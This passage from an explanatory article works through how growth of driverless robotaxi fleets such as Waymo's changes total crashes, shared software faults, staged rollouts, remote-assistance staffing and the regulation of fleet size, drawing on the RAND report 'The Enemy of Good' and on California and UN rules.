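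The two trends are compatible because mileage grew faster than the crash rate fell. If a fleet halves its crash rate and drives six times as far, it has three times as many crashes. Part of the fall in Waymo's rate presumably comes from the federal reporting rule, which has excluded some minor contacts since June 2025. But this change can't explain most of a tenfold drop, because Waymo estimates that only about 41% of its collisions were very light.

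Most of the Los Angeles crashes were minor. Just over 80% of those in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and 82 of the 186 happened while the Waymo was stopped. Fewer than 1%, or at most one crash, caused a suspected serious injury.

A city planning its emergency services needs the number of crashes, because each one takes up a street and perhaps an ambulance, while a passenger deciding whether to ride needs the crash rate. Neither figure shows whether Waymo increased the county's total crashes, which also depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replaced.

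### A fault in every car

A shared fault is a defect present in every vehicle that runs the same software, map or remote service. Let r be the rate of failures it causes per mile, M the fleet's miles per day, and T the number of days from the first failure to a complete repair. If the first failure triggers the repair and the cars keep driving in the meantime, the expected number of failures before the repair is complete is

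1 + rMT

The 1 is the failure that reveals the fault, and rMT is the number of failures that follow during the repair. The table uses a rate of one failure in 50 million miles and a repair time of 42 days. Both values are illustrative, although Waymo also took 42 days in 2026 to fully install an update after the freeway entries of 18 May.

| | 4 million miles a week | 40 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
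| Average wait for the first failure | 12.5 weeks | 9 days |
| Expected failures before the repair is complete | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Chance of at least one more failure during the repair | 38% | 99% |
| Expected failures if the operator stops the affected driving within a day | 1.01 | 1.1 |

The larger fleet has about four times as many failures rather than ten, because the repair starts sooner. To get back to 1.5 expected failures, its operator would have to finish the repair in about four days. An operator whose fleet grows tenfold has to respond ten times as fast to keep the expected number of failures the same. Engineers can rarely speed up a software repair that much, but they can often take the cars off the affected roads within hours. The last row of the table shows how much that helps.

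The formula is optimistic because it assumes that staff recognise the first failure and that the repair works. If staff recognise only one failure in four, an average of four occur before the repair starts, and the expected totals rise to 4.5 and 8.8. Several of Waymo's repairs did not work. If each attempt has an even chance of success, the operator needs two rounds of detection and repair on average, which doubles the totals in the table to about 3 and 12.

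### Why failures arrive in clusters

An average failure rate doesn't show how failures cluster. Suppose a fleet has one failure every ten days on average. If failures are independent, a day with five or more will occur about once in 36,000 years. If failures instead always involve five cars, because a confusing road closure catches five before the operator diverts the rest, the average rate is the same but a day with five failures occurs every 50 days on average. An analyst who assumed independence would dismiss as impossible a day like the one when seven Waymos entered closed lanes.

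How an operator expands affects the size of these clusters. Putting ten times as many cars into one city does not add road closures, but up to ten times as many cars may drive into each one. Spreading the same cars over ten cities instead produces more clusters of about the original size. The same number of failures can do more harm in a dense fleet, because five cars stopped at one junction may block an ambulance, while five in separate districts delay a few people. A failed remote service is worse still, because it can stop every car that depends on it, which may be the whole fleet. The stoppage in Wuhan involved at least 100 cars.

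Insurers have a similar problem with software. Jang's model gives each version its own effect on the rate of insurance claims, which applies in every city where that version runs. On the model's logarithmic scale, an effect of 0.5 multiplies the claim rate everywhere by 1.65. If these effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, a value that Jang's starting assumptions allow for but not a measured one, the typical relative error in a forecast of μ claims is

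√(1/μ + 0.28)

If claims were independent, the relative error in the expected number of claims, μ, would be √(1/μ), or 32% for an insurer who expects 10 claims and 10% for one who expects 100. With the shared effect, the errors are 62% and 54%. Insuring ten times as many cars averages out chance events on individual streets, but it barely reduces the risk that the software is worse than expected.

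### Releasing software in stages

An operator can limit the failures caused by a new fault by installing each release on a small part of the fleet first. Suppose a release has a fault that causes one failure per 100,000 miles, the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and the operator needs a day after the first failure to restore the old version. The expected number of failures is 6.7 if every car gets the release at once and 1.3 if only 5% do. For a fleet ten times as large, the figures are 58 and 3.9, so a large operator prevents many more failures by staging releases and can start with an even smaller share of its cars.

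Staged rollouts are poor at catching rare faults. In two weeks, 5% of the smaller fleet drives 400,000 miles. A fault that causes one failure in 50 million miles has less than a 1% chance of causing one over that distance, so it will almost certainly reach every car. By the rule of three, a trial of that length with no failures rules out only failure rates above about one in 133,000 miles. Restoring the old version doesn't help if the fault was already in it or is in a map that both versions use.

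Keeping all the first-stage cars in one district makes it easier to watch them and contain a failure, but if that district is in Phoenix, engineers will learn little about how the cars handle heavy rain. Spreading the cars over several cities covers more conditions, with fewer miles in each.

An operator that runs different software versions at the same time has to send each car only where its software allows. Waymo failed to do this in the October 2025 crash in which a pickup truck fell from US Route 101. According to Understanding AI, the company was testing freeway driving at the time and had not yet enabled it on every car. A routing error sent a car without that approval onto the freeway. The restriction, which was meant to limit the risk of freeway driving, left the car unable to continue, and it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp.

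### When many cars ask for help at once

Remote assistance can turn a minor difficulty into a citywide stoppage if many cars need help at the same time. The average number of busy staff equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Suppose each of 1,000 cars requests help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes to handle. The operator then receives 8.3 requests a minute, which keeps about 17 people busy. If a power failure makes each car request help every five minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute and the operator needs 400 people.

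Managers normally employ some spare staff to cover random peaks. For independent questions, the number of people needed at any moment has a standard deviation of about the square root of its average. This illustrative table adds two standard deviations to the average:

| | 1,000 cars | 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average staff busy | 17 | 167 |
| Staff on duty | 25 | 193 |
| Increase in questions that uses up the spare staff | 50% | 16% |

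The larger operation looks more efficient, with 19 staff per 1,000 cars instead of 25, because random peaks in different places partly cancel out. When a storm or a blackout affects all the cars together, the peaks coincide, and the larger fleet has fewer spare staff relative to its normal load. An operator that cuts its staffing ratio as it grows, based on ordinary days, makes this weakness worse.

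The queue for an overloaded service also stays long. Suppose the 25 staff serve 1,000 cars during the blackout, and each car drives for three minutes after an answer before asking again. The staff can answer 12.5 questions a minute, so the queue settles at about 940 cars, each waiting about 75 minutes for a two-minute answer.

Real cars behave less uniformly, but a similar failure occurred during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times that day. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold on one of those calls.

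No operator is likely to keep 16 times its usual staff in reserve, so the cars must send fewer requests for help. A car must be able to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, or at least park somewhere safe, without remote assistance. Waymo's update after the blackout was a step in that direction.

### What a larger fleet gains

A larger fleet also encounters rare events sooner. An event that occurs once in a billion miles takes almost five years to appear, on average, in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, but only about six months in one that drives 40 million. Once the fault that caused the event is repaired, every later mile is safer.

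For this reason, an individual passenger may be safer in the larger fleet. In the shared-fault example, the smaller fleet drives 208 million miles in a year and has about 1.5 failures, or 0.7 per 100 million miles. The larger fleet drives ten times as far and has 5.8 failures, or 0.3 per 100 million miles. Total harm rises with fleet size while each passenger's risk falls, as long as the operator repairs the faults it finds.

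The larger gain comes from replacing human drivers, who crash more often. Waymo (2026) estimated in March that its cars, which were driving just over 4 million miles a week, prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. If the fault that causes one failure in 50 million miles seriously injured someone every time and was never repaired, it would cause about four such crashes a year. The fleet would still do much more good than harm. At ten times the size, it would prevent about 460 serious-injury crashes a year, and the fault would cause about 42.

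In this simple calculation, fleet growth multiplies the cars' existing benefit or harm relative to human drivers, but can't turn one into the other. Clustered failures complicate this because the harm from many simultaneous failures can grow faster than the number of failures. The effect also depends on which journeys the cars replace.

### *The Enemy of Good*

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing driverless cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios and found none in which waiting saved more lives in the long term. In some, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over the first 15 years, the early policy did better in "nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous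 vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two scenarios:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, 10% safer than people | 2040, nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | By 2035 | At launch |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

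RAND describes the underlying model as a tool that calculates deaths from the user's assumptions, including how fast travel grows and how the safety of ordinary cars changes, so its results are not forecasts.

In a simplified calculation that holds total travel constant, the lives saved in a year are roughly the number of road deaths without driverless cars, times the share of miles those cars drive, times their safety advantage. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, so cars that drive 1% of the miles and are 10% safer would save about 40 people a year, while cars that drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer would save nearly 29,000. Almost all the benefit of an early start would therefore come decades later, and it depends on early sales making the cars improve and spread sooner than they otherwise would.

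That assumption is plausible for faults that appear only on the road. It is weaker where supervised test drives or simulation could reveal the same faults with less risk to the public. It is weaker still if Koopman is right that a heavy tail of surprises can stall the cycle of driving and fixing. If progress stalled when the cars were 10% safer, they would still save a few lives each year, but not the 1.1 million.

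The early policy also requires regulators to know that the cars are 10% safer, but they could easily approve cars that are 10% worse. According to RAND's earlier mileage study, demonstrating a 20% lower death rate would take 11 billion miles, and demonstrating a 10% lower rate takes roughly four times that distance. Kalra also concedes that nobody has an accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given threshold.

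Extra travel can also reduce the safety benefit, especially under the early policy, although RAND's model allows for it. If cars are 10% safer, the benefit disappears once people travel 11% farther because riding is easy, whereas travel would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit of cars that are 90% safer. Waymo's claim to have avoided 841 injury crashes has the same problem. It implies that human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes over the same miles, compared with Waymo's 185. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, which is possible because nearly half of its California miles carry no passenger, the number avoided falls to about 330, which is still a large benefit. The benefit would be greater if many passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk.

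The people who bear the early risk are often not the ones who benefit. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that California is taking on much of the "trial and error" as a test bed. A cyclist in San Francisco shares the road with a new software version even if she never rides in a robotaxi. But if robotaxis are delayed, the people human drivers hit in the meantime won't have agreed to that risk either. The uneven split of risk and benefit is therefore a better argument for giving affected cities a say in how fleets grow than for delaying the cars everywhere. San Diego's council voted in September 2026 to ask the state for authority over when and how robotaxis operate there.

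Loss of public trust may be the most serious problem for the early policy. Kalra warns that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time, and she thinks the right threshold probably lies between the two extremes. The risk of a backlash grows with fleet size. Suppose each fatal crash involving a driverless car has a 1% chance of causing a national halt, whoever was at fault. A fleet driving 40 million miles a week, with a fatal-crash rate 10% below the human rate, would be in about 41 such crashes a year. The yearly chance of a halt would then be about 34%. If the fleet's rate were 90% below the human rate, the chance would be less than 5%. The 1% is a guess, but ignoring this risk is likely to result in too low a threshold.

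Surveys suggest that public trust in driverless cars is already low. In a Berkeley survey described by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, 51% of pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers in San Francisco trusted driverless cars, compared with 72.5% of the people who rode in them. In a national poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, 61% of respondents said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns.

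RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the report. On injuries, Waymo's cars appear to be well past the 10% threshold and close to the stricter one, so the choice between the two now matters mainly for newer operators and for roads where Waymo's record is poor.

### Who decides how fast a fleet grows

Waymo decides internally when its driving system is ready, using formal acceptance criteria that it has published in a paper. It then expands each service in stages, according to its announcements from the summer of 2026. The cars first drive with a specialist on board. They then drive without one, at first only for employees, then for invited riders, and finally for anyone with the app. In Houston, the invited stage lasted from February to August and covered more than 100,000 riders. In Dallas, Waymo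 planned driverless freeway tests as the last step before offering freeway rides to the public.

These steps limit who rides and where the cars go. The announcements don't link any of them to fleet size, and they describe the acceptance criteria as a test of whether the driving system is ready. An operator can pass such a test and still be unprepared for a fleet ten times as large if its repairs are too slow or it has too few remote staff.

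California's rules of 28 April 2026 allow the state's DMV to order a company to reduce the number of cars it operates each day in a given area. The DMV can also restrict the roads, weather or hours in which the cars drive, or require a person on board. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. Before these rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet.

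The shared-fault model can help in choosing between a smaller fleet and a ban on certain roads. In the example with 40 million miles a week, halving the fleet cuts the expected number of further failures during a repair from 4.8 to 2.4. If the fault appears only on freeways, a freeway ban cuts that number to zero and lets every car keep driving elsewhere. The DMV chose such a ban for Waymo. A smaller fleet makes more sense when the problem is overloaded remote staff or too many cars at the same junctions, because no single type of road causes these problems.

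Regulators can cut a fleet once there is a problem, but the entry requirements don't depend on how many cars a company plans to run. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the cars and the operation are safe. By the rule of three, driving 50,000 miles without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one in 17,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 240 failures a week. The mileage rule can therefore filter out very poor systems, but a large fleet needs much stronger evidence from the safety case.

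The rules improve the data on clusters by requiring companies to report their total mileage, each "immobilization", and whether several of their cars were immobilized at the same time. However, the definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while it waits for advice, then continues by itself, would apparently not count. Many of the 1,593 stops during the San Francisco blackout may have been of this kind.

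Other provisions put indirect pressure on staffing. Remote staff must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and an operator must direct its cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. Both deadlines become harder to meet as the fleet grows. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules don't change the commission's separate requirements.

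A United Nations vehicle forum approved an international regulation for driverless vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the text will become UN Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027. In September, officials were still reviewing the document that explains how to interpret the regulation, according to session reports published by GlobalAutoRegs.

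The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark, as a Japanese delegate explains in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Neither these reports nor the UN's own announcement mentions a limit on fleet size. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of a parallel global technical regulation, which requires the manufacturer to show that the remaining risk is below an "unreasonable" level. If regulators measure that risk per mile, a fleet of 40,000 cars can pass on the same evidence as one of 400, although it would have a hundred times as many failures. Regulators could account for fleet size by asking for the expected number of failures at the planned size and the time the operator needs to stop its cars after the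 first failure.
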